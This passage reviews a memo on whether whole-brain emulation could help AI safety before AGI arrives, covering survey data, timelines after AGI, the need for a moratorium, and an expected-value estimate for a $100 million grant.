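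The commenter who defended connectome mapping under the post argued that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that small studies have already measured most of what a whole-brain map could reveal about it. The map would be more useful for the parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion. Those parts consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. Knowing how evolution gave people the capacity for kindness might help developers give it to AI, and would do little to make AI more capable.

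The post's author replied that many people had promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little AI progress, with bad results, and that funders had been unable to tell the good projects from the bad. The commenter answered that past failures are a reason to examine such arguments closely, not to reject them all. Their underlying disagreement is about strategy. The author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, through means including treaties and social pressure. The commenter thinks a worldwide halt to basic research is very unlikely, so somebody has to solve the safety problem in time. The commenter has the better argument about connectomes, since the post's argument is about projects that aim at a complete emulation, and the author concedes that a connectome alone would not produce one.

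### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Researchers disagreed about emulation's prospects well before today's language models existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents could choose several of 17 answers. None of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose emulation, compared with 46% of respondents at two conferences on AGI. With so few replies from the most-cited authors, the survey can't rule out that up to about 10% of such authors favoured emulation. The conferences were in Oxford, and Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other, which may have attracted people interested in emulation.

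Across all groups, 29% of respondents chose emulation, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. About a third chose methods that were completely unknown at the time. Neural networks trained on large datasets have since advanced much further than emulation.

The memo therefore expects AGI to come first. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. AGI could then take over the research, but some of the steps would still take physical time:

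| Step after AGI | Months | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 | Each attempt needs a scan and a comparison with real behaviour |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |

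Each step mostly has to wait for the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about 6 months as a very optimistic figure and more than 12 months as a realistic one.

Even 12 months may be too short. Scanning in three months instead of a year would raise the number of microscopes needed from 16,000 to 64,000, and the memo estimates that the world produces only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Factories would have to expand enormously while the earlier steps were under way. If Eth is right that dead tissue can't reveal enough, someone would also have to develop his probes. On the other hand, molecular simulations might replace most of the experiments on neurons, and the memo acknowledges that it doesn't closely examine what else a superintelligence might invent.

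If automation had made research much faster, AI could also advance a great deal in a year. Emulations could then influence how people build superintelligence only if almost everyone had agreed to wait for them. The memo concludes that emulation could matter for safety only during a global moratorium on further AI development.

Salamon mentions a similar possibility, in which a partly controlled AI produces emulations that then design the next AI. The pause would be difficult to enforce because it would have to allow AI good enough to do decades of neuroscience in a year, while stopping everyone from using that AI to build a better one. If AI progress stalled for several decades instead, emulation might come first without a pause.

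### What $100 million would buy

The memo also estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AGI is ten years away. The author guesses that the field will spend $600 million in that time, and that this work will shorten the schedule after AGI by only two months, because AGI would redo most of it. An extra $100 million would be about 15% of the total, so it would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. If AGI is 3, 5 or 20 years away, the gain is between 0.1 and 0.3 months.

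Nine days make a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Let h be the chance of collapse per month, T the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the collapse falls within the saved time is roughly

h Δ e<sup>−hT</sup>

This is largest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it comes to about 0.9%. The actual rate of collapse is unlikely to be the ideal one, so the author lowers the figure to 0.3% and multiplies it by three more numbers:

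| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance that emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses | 0.3% | The formula's maximum, lowered by judgement |
| Chance that emulations would help with safety at all | 10% | Guess |
| Chance that world politics permits a moratorium, given that they would help | 10% | Guess |
| Reduction in risk if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points | Assumption that the author calls generous |

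The product is 0.0003 percentage points, or about one chance in 330,000 of preventing a catastrophe. Only the formula's maximum was calculated, using a guess for Δ and a rough estimate of T. If the last three inputs were each off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27.

The memo suggests that a smaller grant could be better value, because $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million. But applying the memo's method for $100 million to $10 million gives a saving of only 0.02 to 0.05 months if AGI came within about ten years, which removes most of the smaller grant's advantage.

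The estimate also leaves out possible harm. Suppose spending the $100 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving AI developers an important learning rule from the brain, and that having this rule raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected harm would be about three times the estimated benefit. These numbers are guesses too, but they show that even a small chance of spillover could outweigh the benefit.

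The estimate also doesn't count anything researchers might learn before they finish an emulation. According to the memo, any useful findings about reward and human values would come long before then. The commenter's case for mapping the brain's innate drives depends on such findings, so it doesn't require a finished emulation or a moratorium.
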